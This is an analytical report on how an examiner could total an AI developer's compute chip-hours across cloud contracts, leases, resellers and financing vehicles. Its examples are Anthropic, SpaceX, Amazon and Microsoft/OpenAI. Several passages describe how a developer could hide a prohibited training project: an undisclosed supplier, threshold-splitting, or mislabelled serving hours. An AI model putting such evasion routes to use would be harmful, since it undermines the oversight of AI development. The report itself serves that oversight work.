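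SpaceX may also have charged more for the capacity it added after June. CoreWeave's managers said on an earnings call that its prices had risen about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. If SpaceX raised its prices as much, the additional $1.85 billion a month would buy chip-hours at $7.24 each. The last column of the table estimates electricity use by assuming about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, based on the 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips that Anthropic announced for Colossus 1, the first SpaceX data center it rented.

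| Price per chip-hour | Basis | Chips for $3.1 billion a month | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | assumed | 2.1 million | 2.9 GW |
| $4 | assumed | 1.1 million | 1.4 GW |
| $5.27 | SpaceX's June terms | 810,000 | 1.1 GW |
| $5.27 for the June capacity, $7.24 for the rest | June terms plus CoreWeave's price rises | 675,000 | 0.9 GW |

The $2 estimate is very hard to believe, because 2.9 gigawatts is 70% more than CoreWeave had running for all its customers. The last two estimates are more plausible but unconfirmed. The figure of 810,000 is the June count scaled up, so it isn't independent evidence, and neither company has published a chip count for the October terms.

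Using a price of $2 instead of $5.27 would overstate the number of chips by 1.3 million, or about 11.5 billion chip-hours over a year. An examiner who found that many unexplained chip-hours should check whether the price is wrong before suspecting Anthropic.

### Why prices differ

Contract length probably accounts for much of SpaceX's high price. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its short-term computing costs significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. CoreWeave's average price gives an idea of the difference. Its third-quarter revenue, annualized, was about $9 billion per running gigawatt. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly $1.40 to $2.10 per chip-hour, well under half SpaceX's price. CoreWeave's true prices are probably somewhat higher, because a data center can have power before its customers accept the racks.

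Applying one price to both kinds of contract can cause a large error. Suppose all $5.0 billion of Anthropic's short-term computing in the third quarter cost $5.27 per chip-hour, and the other $4.9 billion cost $2. Anthropic would have received about 3.4 billion chip-hours. Dividing the full $9.86 billion by $2 gives 4.9 billion, 46% too many.

The date of the contract also matters. CoreWeave's managers said that Nvidia's older Ampere and Hopper GPUs (the H100 is a Hopper) cost 30–50% more in the third quarter than in the second. Dividing spending by June prices would therefore overstate the chip-hours a developer bought in September, though the increase would not affect a developer that had fixed its price in 2025. Global Data Center Hub notes that these figures come from remarks on a call, not a published price index.

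**Chip types** differ in how much work they do in an hour. These are approximate peak speeds for low-precision arithmetic, as published by the manufacturers:

| Chip | Operations per second | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.65 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Google's seventh-generation TPU | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 |
| One GPU in Nvidia's GB200 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 |

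A fair price for a TPU-hour could easily be three times a fair price for a Trainium2-hour, so the examiner needs a separate price for each chip type. These prices are hard to find for Anthropic's Google and Amazon contracts because the companies blacked out many of them.

SpaceX's price looks lower per H100-equivalent hour than per chip-hour. Colossus 1 holds a mixture of H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to devtake. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. Anthropic then added GB200 capacity in the second data center, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. If the 105,000 chips added between May and June were all GB200s and the first 220,000 count as H100s, the 325,000 chips would do the work of about 480,000 H100s, at $3.55 per H100-hour. At that price, $3.1 billion a month buys the equivalent of 1.2 million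 H100s. That is close to the estimate that assumed a price of $4, but only because the unit has changed from chips to H100s.

**Included services** also change the price. A cloud bill can cover storage, networking, ordinary processors and technical support as well as AI chips. If a tenth of the $8 billion in the Amazon example paid for these other services, the bill would cover 3.6 billion chip-hours instead of 4 billion. A chip lease may leave out costs that a cloud price includes. If the developer rents the building and electricity separately, as Anthropic does from TeraWulf, the lease's price per chip-hour would be lower than a cloud company's price for the same chip.

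### Contracts stated in gigawatts

For contracts stated in gigawatts, such as AMD's agreement with OpenAI, the examiner can skip dollars entirely:

*chip-hours = power ÷ power per chip × hours available*

Power per chip varies a lot. At Colossus 1 it is about 1.4 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would run about 730,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts, a reasonable guess for newer Nvidia systems, a gigawatt would run 500,000. Cape Fear Advisors cites reports that Google's cloud deal with Anthropic covers up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt, or about 1 kilowatt per TPU. An examiner who assumes the wrong chip could get the chip count wrong by a factor of two.

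The chip estimate also depends on how the contract measures power. Some companies quote only the power that reaches the computers, while others include cooling and other equipment. If the 1 gigawatt includes cooling and other equipment, and these use a fifth as much power as the computers, the estimate would fall from 730,000 chips to about 610,000.

When a contract gives both gigawatts and dollars, the examiner can use one to check the other. Oracle's $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, or about $2.10 to $3 per chip-hour at 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip. That is a believable price for a five-year contract, so the two Oracle figures probably describe the same capacity.

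Amazon's figures don't match as well. Anthropic's contract covers up to 5 gigawatts, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The average minimum of $11 billion a year is about $2.2 billion per gigawatt, roughly a quarter of what CoreWeave earns per gigawatt. Amazon's own Trainium chips may be cheaper than Nvidia's, but probably not by that much. More likely, Anthropic will either spend far more than its minimum or have much less than 5 gigawatts for most of the ten years. At CoreWeave's rate, $11 billion a year would pay for only 1.2 gigawatts. If the examiner entered the full 5 gigawatts from the first year, the reconciliation could show millions of unexplained chips that Amazon had never installed.

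## Join the records of several providers

After converting each contract into chip-hours, the examiner can add up the register to get the developer's total, provided no supplier is missing and no two rows describe the same chips. The examiner can't check either condition from one provider's records, because each provider records only its own sales.

### What each provider can see

A provider knows what it billed the developer, which chips it made available and roughly how hard they worked. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that this information is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure how much computing a workload used. To check finer details, such as what data went into a model, the provider would need access to the developer's code and data.

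None of this covers the developer's other suppliers. If Anthropic is SpaceX's Customer B, SpaceX supplied about half of Anthropic's computing, by cost, in the third quarter of 2026 and has no records of the rest. Anthropic also has an ordinary business reason to withhold information from its suppliers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies it competes with could learn about its business and computing needs.

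A developer can hide a project without splitting it between providers. Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips, and the examiner gets complete logs from the three cloud companies that supply 196,000 of them. The developer runs a prohibited project on the other 4,000, which it rents from a small firm and never mentions. The three companies' logs match the declared work except for some idle time. In three months, the 4,000 chips provide 8.8 million chip-hours. If they are H100s, that is enough for about three of the 10²⁵-operation training runs in the earlier example.

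Keeping the project with one supplier is also easier for the developer, because the chips in a large training run exchange results constantly and the links between different companies' data centers are usually much slower than those inside a single data center. An examiner who has records for 98% of the chips should therefore ask who supplies the other 2% instead of treating them as a rounding error.

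### A contract does not show the kind of work

Filling gaps in the records by assuming that each provider does one kind of work can lead to errors. For example, Anthropic has called Amazon its "primary training partner", but an examiner who therefore counted all of its Amazon chips as training could miss any customer traffic that runs on them.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which workloads run on which chips across its cloud providers. Forlini lists Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia and AMD GPUs among the chips it covers. Anthropic presents the software as a way to keep costs down and depend less on any one supplier. In its April announcement with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic said that using several kinds of chip let it match each workload to the most suitable one. A cluster could therefore train a model in March and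 serve customers in April under the same contract, so the contract alone may not show how much was spent on each.

Suppose a developer declares 60 million chip-hours of training and 40 million of inference. One provider delivered 70 million chip-hours and another delivered 30 million. If the examiner assumes that all the training ran on the first provider's chips and all the inference on the second's, 10 million chip-hours look unexplained at the first provider and 10 million look missing at the second. But both totals are 100 million, and the developer ran some of its inference on the first provider's chips.

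Totals alone are hard to compare because the same work takes a different number of hours on different chips. Going by peak speeds, work that needs 10 million H100-hours would need about 15 million Trainium2-hours. The developer should therefore declare its work by provider and chip type. The orchestration software probably logs where each job ran, and the examiner can check each provider's part of that log against the provider's own records. This check would miss a secret supplier, because the developer would leave it out.

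Published figures don't show which suppliers' computing was used for which purposes either. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research and development took most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, and gives an estimate that less than a third went to serving customers.

Suppose the share was also a third of the $9.86 billion that Anthropic spent in the next quarter, or $3.3 billion, and that SpaceX supplied $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing. The amount of SpaceX's capacity that went to other work would be $1.7 billion if all the customer traffic ran on SpaceX's chips, and the full $5.0 billion if none of it did. The examiner can't narrow that range, 34–100% of SpaceX's capacity, without usage records.

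### Chains of supply

A provider may also sell computing that it rents from someone else. CNBC reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had signed a deal with CoreWeave to make sure OpenAI had enough computing. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Google would buy capacity from CoreWeave and sell it to OpenAI. OpenAI also has its own contracts with CoreWeave, so it may have used CoreWeave's chips through Microsoft, through Google and directly.

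Microsoft also rents from smaller firms. Nebius announced in September 2025 that it would supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion of GPU capacity through 2031, and IREN announced a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft two months later. Nebius's records would list Microsoft as the customer, no matter which developer's programs ran on the chips.

Suppose an operator runs a cluster of 10,000 chips and rents it for a year to a cloud company, which sells all of it on to a developer. The developer receives 87.6 million chip-hours. An examiner who asks both companies what they supplied to the developer could end up with any of these totals:

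| What the companies report | Operator's figure | Cloud company's figure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the developer as the final user | 87.6 million | 87.6 million | 175.2 million |
| Each reports only the customer that signed its contract | 0 | 87.6 million | 87.6 million |
| The operator reports only its direct customer, and the cloud company reports only chips in its own buildings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

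Both wrong totals come from honest answers.

Matching dollar amounts won't reliably find the duplicate, because the cloud company adds a markup. If the operator charges $2 per chip-hour and the cloud company charges $2.50, their bills for the same chip-hours are $175 million and $219 million, which look like two different purchases. Dividing the larger bill by the operator's price would also give 25% too many chip-hours.

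The examiner should count each cluster once, under the contract that the developer signed, and use the operator's records to check that the chips existed and were running. Every provider also needs to say which of its customers resell computing. Otherwise a developer could rent through a reseller without appearing on the operator's customer list.

Anthropic's chain of providers may extend beyond SpaceX. SpaceX has arranged to lease up to $51.3 billion of GPUs, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Forlini describes the chips behind Anthropic's agreements as GPUs that SpaceX owns, so the leased ones may be for other work. If SpaceX does use some of them for Anthropic, the company that leases them to SpaceX could report the same chips a second time.

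### The $63 billion vehicle

Special purpose vehicles cause a different problem, because different companies own, pay for and operate the same chips, and those companies file separately or not at all. On October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced $63 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic will use. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new vehicle that will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries will start in 2027.

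The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the chips if the vehicle can't pay. Blackstone is the only committed lender for the second-lien debt, whose claim ranks behind the first. Broadcom is providing "residual value support" equal to the first-lien amount. Such support generally covers some of the loss if equipment is worth less than the lenders expected.

| Role | Company | Where the role could appear |
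|---|---|---|
| Makes and sells the chips | Broadcom | in Broadcom's sales |
| Owns the chips | the vehicle | probably in no public filing |
| Lends the money | the banks and Blackstone | inside much larger loan totals |
| Supports the first-lien debt | Broadcom | in Broadcom's filings |
| Pays the rent | Anthropic | in Anthropic's lease commitments |
| Operates the chips | not announced | possibly nowhere |

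Broadcom filed its October 27 notice to the SEC under the heading for debts and off-balance-sheet obligations, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). An examiner who searched only for purchases of computing would probably miss it. Cape Fear Advisors found the earlier $35 billion vehicle in the filings of Google, Broadcom, the investment firm Apollo and the insurer Athene.

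Adding up the companies' filings would count the same chips several times. Broadcom will record a sale, the lenders will record loans and Anthropic will record rent. Only the lease should go into the register as computing. Its rent includes the cost of borrowing, so the examiner has to divide it by a rental price per chip-hour to estimate chip-hours. The $63 billion is better evidence of how many chips the vehicle can buy.

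The register already has a $63 billion entry for Broadcom, from a press report published months before the vehicle existed. The two sums could cover the same chips or match by coincidence. Until the examiner has the contracts, the total should include only one of them.

Anthropic's $125.2 billion of rent for leased equipment may also include payments for the vehicle's chips. Repaying a $63 billion loan at 10% interest in five equal yearly payments would cost about $83 billion in total, so even if the chips are included, they probably don't account for all of the rent.

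**The operator** matters most to an examiner who wants to know what the chips were used for. Forlini reports that under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's program for leasing chips in dedicated data centers, outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings. Global Data Center Hub names Fluidstack USA I Inc. as one of these partners. The companies haven't announced whether the vehicle's chips will go to a site that Fluidstack runs.

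A cloud company normally logs which customer had which chips so that it can bill for them. A vehicle that exists to hold chips and debt has no such log. Its landlord can measure electricity use, and the data center's operator may monitor the machines for faults, but Anthropic would probably have the best record of the jobs run on the chips. Moving from cloud contracts to leased chips could therefore leave the examiner with less independent evidence, even if Anthropic's spending stayed the same.

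### Match the rows

To find duplicates, the examiner compares the rows on four details.

1. **Site.** Record the building that holds the chips. A chip can't be in two buildings at once, so rows with different sites in the same month describe different computing. Augment Pulse relays reports that the chips in the earlier vehicle are going to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. If so, they aren't the chips for TeraWulf's site in Kentucky.

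2. **Legal entity.** Record the exact companies that signed, then their parents. The landlord in TeraWulf's lease, for example, is a subsidiary called Raylan Data LLC. Searching filings for the developer's name works best with small suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of seven supply contracts with the suppliers' revenue. The four suppliers for which Anthropic's contract was worth 39% or more of revenue all named it somewhere in their 2026 filings. Microsoft (2.1%) and Google's parent Alphabet (4.1%) did not, and Alphabet referred only to "a private company". Amazon named Anthropic although its contract was worth just 1.5% of revenue.

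3. **Chip type.** Check whether two names refer to the same chip. A week before the $63 billion announcement, Chang (2026), in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*, described a $60 billion package called Project North Star that would buy about 1.5 gigawatts of Google TPUs. The announcement called the chips Broadcom XPUs, a name Broadcom uses for custom AI chips. Broadcom helps design the TPU, and Cape Fear Advisors uses the name North Star for the $63 billion vehicle, so these are almost certainly the same chips. At 1 kilowatt per chip, entering them twice would add 1.5 million chips that don't exist, or 13 billion chip-hours a year.

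4. **Period.** Record the first and last day that the developer had the chips. If two developers used the same chips in different months, as could happen with SpaceX's, both rows are correct.

If two rows agree on all four details, the examiner keeps one. If one row covers a building and the other covers chips, and they agree on site and period, the examiner joins them and counts only the chips. Public records often lack one of the details, usually the site. Comparing the $63 billion vehicle with TeraWulf's lease shows how far an outside analyst can get:

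| | $63 billion vehicle | TeraWulf lease | Could they be the same cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | not published | Hawesville, Kentucky | unknown |
| Legal entities | the vehicle leases to Anthropic | Raylan Data LLC leases to Anthropic, PBC | yes, one owns chips and the other a building |
| Chip type | Broadcom XPUs, reportedly TPUs | none, since the lease covers site and power | yes |
| Period | deliveries from 2027 | late 2027 to early 2028 | yes |
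| Power | about 1.5 gigawatts | about 401 megawatts | yes, for up to 27% of the chips |

The dates fit fairly well. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic arranges computing 12–18 months before it becomes available, so computing from an October 2026 deal would become available between October 2027 and April 2028. But Anthropic could just as well put other chips in Kentucky, and no company has publicly connected the two contracts.

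The examiner should therefore calculate the total both ways. If the Kentucky site holds some of the vehicle's chips, it adds nothing to the total. Otherwise, it adds about 400,000 chips at 1 kilowatt each, or 3.5 billion chip-hours a year. An auditor could settle this with one delivery record showing where the vehicle's chips went.

### Why separate reporting thresholds miss the total

An authority could avoid some of this work by making providers report their largest customers. The United States began to set up a similar requirement under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models, with an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

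A threshold like this fails if each provider applies it only to its own chips. A developer could do 60% of a 10²⁶-operation training run with one provider, copy the partly trained model to a second and finish it there. The first would see 6 × 10²⁵ operations and the second 4 × 10²⁵, so neither would report anything. Copying the model is easier than training at both providers at once, because the two sets of chips never have to work together.

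Thresholds on a customer's total chip-hours have the same weakness:

*largest total that escapes reporting = number of providers × threshold*

If every provider reported customers that used more than 1 million chip-hours in a quarter, a developer that stayed just below this at ten providers could use almost 10 million without being reported. That is more than twice the 4.4 million that 2,000 chips provide in three months. The threshold would have to be below 440,000 to catch a project of 4.4 million chip-hours spread evenly over ten providers. Only 200 chips running for a quarter would reach that level, so the authority would receive reports on many startups and university groups.

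Combining the reports fixes this, if one authority receives all of them. Every provider would have to use the same unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and the same reporting periods. Each report would also need to identify the customer's parent company, so that the authority could add up usage across a developer's subsidiaries. The combined reports would still miss customers that fall below every provider's threshold. The authority could require providers to report every chip-hour used by the developers it is checking, and keep a threshold for everyone else. A shell company with no known connection to a developer could still avoid being reported by staying under that threshold.

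Under a similar rule, US banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to a single agency, and a customer who splits deposits to avoid a report commits a crime. A rule for computing would also need to ban splitting, or a developer could legally keep every account under the threshold.

Compute sold through resellers would be counted twice in the combined total, as in the earlier example of one cluster with two reports. Each report therefore has to give the site and chip type and identify the customer as the final user or a reseller. The authority can then use the four-part match to remove duplicates before comparing the total with the developer's declaration.

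Heim and colleagues think such a scheme would work only if many countries adopted it, since developers could otherwise move their work to a country with weaker oversight. Anthropic already has a reported $10 billion contract for computing in Norway, which would buy 5 billion chip-hours over six years at $2 per chip-hour. A US authority might have no right to see the supplier's records.

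## Decide whose computing it is when a cloud company runs the model

Cloud companies resell models as well as chips. A business that wants Claude, Anthropic's family of models, can buy it from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. If it buys through Bedrock, its requests may run in an Amazon data center, and the examiner has to decide whether to count the chip-hours in Amazon's total or Anthropic's.

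The question affects a large part of Anthropic's business. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts total revenue for the half-year at $16.3 billion, so the marketplaces supplied about $7.8 billion.

### Who pays for the chips

The developer may pay for the chips itself, under its ordinary contract with the cloud company. The cloud company then collects the customer's money, keeps a commission and passes on the rest. In a second arrangement, the cloud company runs the model on chips it pays for and gives the developer a share of the revenue. In a third, it builds a licensed copy of the model into its own product, such as an office assistant, and pays the developer either a fee or nothing.

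| Arrangement | Computing in the developer's accounts | Computing in the cloud company's accounts | Does the developer declare it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for the chips | in its computing cost | a sale to the developer | yes |
| Cloud company pays and shares revenue | none, though the cloud company's cut may appear as an expense | in its own costs | no |
| Cloud company runs a licensed copy in its own products | none | in its own costs, mixed with the rest of the product | no |

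Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model. Answering the requests takes 15 chip-hours, which cost $30 at $2 each, and the cloud company charges $15 for making the sale. If the developer pays for the chips, it receives $85 and spends $30 on computing. If the cloud company pays for them, it keeps $45 and passes on $55. The developer ends up with $55 either way, so the examiner can't tell from its profit which company paid for the chips.

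### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud companies differently, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic uses gross recording, which counts everything the customer paid as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net recording for certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, so it counts only the share it receives. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic's October prospectus uses gross recording for its marketplace sales.

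The same $100 sale can therefore look four different ways in the developer's accounts:

| | Revenue | Cloud company's cut, as an expense | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for the chips, gross | $100 | $15 | $30 |
| Developer pays for the chips, net | $85 | none | $30 |
| Cloud company pays for the chips, gross | $100 | $45 | none |
| Cloud company pays for the chips, net | $55 | none | none |

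An examiner could easily overcount the developer's computing if the cloud company pays for the chips and the developer records the sale gross. The $45 expense for the cloud company's cut then includes $30 that the company spent on chips. If the developer reported the whole $45 as a computing cost, an examiner who divided it by $2 per chip-hour would count 22.5 chip-hours that the developer never had.

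Under US accounting rules, a developer reports revenue gross if it is the principal in the sale and net if it is the agent. The principal controls the service before the customer receives it, while an agent only arranges for someone else to provide it. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that much depends on who controls the client relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. She said two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

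A developer could control the service as principal, responsible for what the model does and for its price, while a cloud company controlled the chips and paid for every server. Recording revenue gross is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic pays for the computing.

Anthropic seems to treat the businesses that buy through a marketplace, rather than the cloud companies, as its customers. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that no single customer brought in more than 10% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the three marketplaces together supplied more than 40%, so at least one of them must have supplied over 13%.

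### Who probably pays for Claude's chips

Anthropic doesn't disclose what it earns through each cloud company or what it pays each one, and Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to ask for those figures. Its sections on related parties also leave out its largest relationships. Cape Fear Advisors explains that Anthropic defines its main shareholders and related parties by their voting shares, while Google and Amazon hold nonvoting ones.

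The size of the cloud companies' cut is an indirect clue to whose computing it is. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that recording revenue net of that cut would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6–10%. If marketplaces supplied 48% of revenue, the cloud companies were keeping roughly 13–21 cents of each marketplace dollar.

The 13–21 cents that the cloud companies keep from each dollar of marketplace sales probably isn't enough to pay for the chips. By the estimate in Downing's article, less than a third of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, or under $3.0 billion, went to serving customers. If the cloud companies had paid for all the chips behind marketplace sales, that spending would have covered only Anthropic's $8.5 billion of direct sales, at up to 35 cents per dollar. If marketplace customers cost as much to serve, the cloud companies would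 also have spent up to 35 cents per dollar of sales. They could have made a profit only if serving took less than about a fifth of Anthropic's computing spending.

Anthropic therefore probably pays for the chips behind most of its marketplace sales, and those chip-hours belong in its declaration. The evidence is far from conclusive. Anthropic's direct sales include subscriptions, and its serving costs may include free users, so a dollar of direct revenue may cost more to serve than a dollar from a marketplace. Amazon and Google might also accept a poor margin because they own shares in Anthropic. The 13–21 cents is an average, so one cloud company could have quite different terms from the other two.

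OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft looked very different. According to TechCrunch's report on the leaked figures, Microsoft owed OpenAI only about 20% of its own sales of OpenAI's models. Microsoft could afford to pay for the chips out of the other 80%, so it most likely paid for the computing behind those sales.

Anthropic's higher reported revenue per sale reflects a real difference in who buys the computing, as well as any difference in accounting. Two developers whose models did the same amount of work for cloud customers could therefore need to declare very different numbers of chip-hours.

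### Microsoft's copy of OpenAI's models

Microsoft can sell or use OpenAI's models under a license. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2025), in *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI*, quote Microsoft's 2025 annual report, which describes rights to OpenAI's models and infrastructure "for integration into our products." According to the same passage, OpenAI's API, which programmers use to access its models, ran on Azure and was also available through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

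The same model could therefore run in the same Azure region for two different sellers. OpenAI presumably paid Azure for the computing when a programmer bought access from OpenAI, and Microsoft probably bore the cost when a company bought access from Microsoft. Only the chip-hours behind OpenAI's own sales belong in OpenAI's declaration, even if the chips were identical.

Under the agreement that OpenAI announced in April 2026, Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. Previously, an examiner could at least tell from the royalties in OpenAI's accounts that Microsoft was running the models. Now Microsoft can run them for its own customers on a very large scale without any payment appearing in those accounts. The missing payment isn't a sign of concealment, since the computing belongs to Microsoft.

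OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft end in 2030, two years before Microsoft's license to the models does. These payments do not buy chips. Under the current terms, neither company would share revenue with the other in 2031 or 2032, but Microsoft could still run the models.

The April terms also made Microsoft's license non-exclusive, so OpenAI could let another company run copies too. OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, although they ship first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to. If OpenAI sells a model through a second cloud company, the examiner can't assume that Microsoft's terms apply there, because OpenAI might pay for the chips itself.

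Google, Amazon and Microsoft have similarly mixed roles with Anthropic. According to Zinner, they supply its computing, resell its models and buy those models for their own use or products. Anthropic should declare the computing when Amazon's staff send requests to a service that Anthropic runs, but the computing is Amazon's when Amazon runs a copy of the model on chips from its own pool.

### Count each chip-hour once

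One rule covers all of these cases:

*A chip-hour belongs to the company that could have used the chip for something else during that hour.*

Only the company that could put the chips to other work lists the chip-hours as delivered and declares the work that ran on them. If Anthropic has reserved 10,000 chips from Amazon and uses them to answer Bedrock customers, the chip-hours are Anthropic's, because it could have trained a model on them instead. If Amazon answers those customers from a pool that it also uses for other companies' models, the chip-hours are Amazon's, because Anthropic can't divert the chips.

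The company that pays for the chips can usually decide what they run, so the examiner can start from the bill. When one company pays and another controls the chips, the examiner should attribute the computing to the company in control. A developer might pay a cloud company for each request the cloud company answers, with no say over the chips. The examiner should subtract that charge from the developer's computing cost before dividing by a price per chip-hour. A cloud company might give a developer free use of a cluster to serve the cloud company's customers. The developer could run a secret project there, so the examiner should add those chip-hours to the developer's total, as with promotional credits.

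The following example shows what happens without a rule. A cloud company uses 10 million of its own chip-hours to run a developer's model for customers. The developer has 100 million chip-hours of its own, uses 95 million for other work and leaves 5 million idle. The cloud company has 50 million in total. Besides those 10 million, it uses 37 million for other work and leaves 3 million idle.

| What the companies report about the 10 million | Developer's remainder | Cloud company's remainder | Result |
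|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company lists the chips and declares the work | 5 million | 3 million | correct |
| The cloud company lists the chips, and both declare the work | −5 million | 3 million | the developer seems to have used more than it received |
| The cloud company lists the chips, and neither declares the work | 5 million | 13 million | the cloud company seems to be hiding work |
| Neither lists the chips or declares the work | 5 million | 3 million | the remainders look right, but nobody has checked 10 million chip-hours |

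The negative remainder would alert an examiner to an honest mistake, but a dishonest developer could avoid it. Suppose the developer used 85 million chip-hours for ordinary work and 10 million for a forbidden model. It could declare the 85 million plus the 10 million that the cloud company had used to serve customers. Its remainder would be 5 million, as if it had hidden nothing, and the customers and their requests would be real. Ten million H100-hours is enough for more than three of the 10²⁵-operation training runs in the earlier example.

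If both companies listed the chips as well as the work, each company's remainder would be correct, but an authority adding up the whole industry's computing would count 10 million chip-hours twice. If the chips were the developer's instead, the cloud company could hide other work if both companies claimed this work, and the developer would look suspicious if neither did.

Assigning all the work to the model's developer, so that Anthropic declared every chip-hour spent running Claude, would be simpler but works badly for finding hidden chips. OpenAI would have to declare the work of Microsoft's products, which it probably can't measure, and the examiner would have to add part of Microsoft's computing to OpenAI's delivered total. The rule might suit a law that limits how widely anyone may use a particular model, because one company would report all of that model's use. But an authority that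 wants to know how much a model runs can ask each cloud company for that number separately and keep it out of the remainder.

The control rule has a weakness too, because it moves chip-hours from the developer's reconciliation to the cloud company's, which perhaps nobody is checking. A developer's engineers could run a forbidden project on chips that the cloud company said were serving its own customers. The rule would assign those chip-hours to the developer, since its engineers chose the work, but no payment would lead the examiner to them.

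Microsoft also needs checking as a developer. According to Usvyatsky and McKenna's summary of its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft is allowed to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that broadly matches human abilities) independently. If Microsoft used its chips to train such a system, the work would belong in Microsoft's declaration, and reconciling only OpenAI's spending could not reveal it.

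## Obtain the records that settle the question

Many of the wide ranges in the earlier estimates exist only because an outside analyst can't see a document that someone else has. SpaceX, for example, knows how many chips it supplies for its monthly fee. An examiner with the power to ask for records, or a developer willing to share them, has to decide which to get first and how much to trust the companies that produce them.

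### Five kinds of record

The table is ordered from the weakest evidence of delivered chip-hours to the strongest. An allocation log is a provider's record of which customer had which chips and when.

| Record | Who produces it | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public filing | the developer or a supplier | that a contract exists, and its minimum | prices, chip types and deliveries |
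| Unredacted contract | both sides | the price of each chip type, start dates, credits and exit terms | whether the chips arrived |
| Invoice with credit and set-off lines | the provider | how many chip-hours it charged for, and how the developer paid | free hours, and what ran |
| Allocation log | the provider | which customer had which chips, and when | providers that nobody has listed |
| Measurement at the data center | a meter or an inspector | that the chips exist and draw power | which customer was using them |

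The strongest records, such as electricity meter readings, are also the narrowest. A meter covers one building, so an examiner who collected only meter readings could know a great deal about a few sites and nothing about a cluster rented elsewhere. A prospectus is weaker evidence, but it covers every supplier that the developer thinks important.

An invoice is useful only if it lists each form of payment separately. For the hypothetical $10 million contract, the provider would list 4.5 million chip-hours for $9 million and then subtract the $3 million credit. An examiner who saw only the $6 million balance would count 3 million chip-hours and miss a third of the total.

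Measurements depend least on anyone's honesty, but they are too imprecise to use alone. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data center, whereas precise readings for each chip might require changes to the servers. Colossus 1 draws about 300 megawatts, so a 1% meter error would be 3 megawatts. That is enough to run about 2,100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, the size of the project the examiner is trying to find. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

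Counting the machines in person can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines run and check the identity of whoever shows them around.

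### What public filings withhold

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October prospectus, and Rijo found that it cited the same securities rule for every passage it blacked out, paragraph (b)(10)(iv) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 229.601 (Item 601) Exhibits* (2023). The section sets out the documents companies must attach to their filings.

The law firm Skadden (2024) explains that a company can black out information in an exhibit if the information is not material and the company actually and customarily treats it as private or confidential. Companies used to apply to the SEC for permission, but since the SEC changed its rules in 2019 and 2020, they can make the judgment themselves. According to the SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2*, a company doesn't have to provide the unredacted exhibit unless the SEC asks for it.

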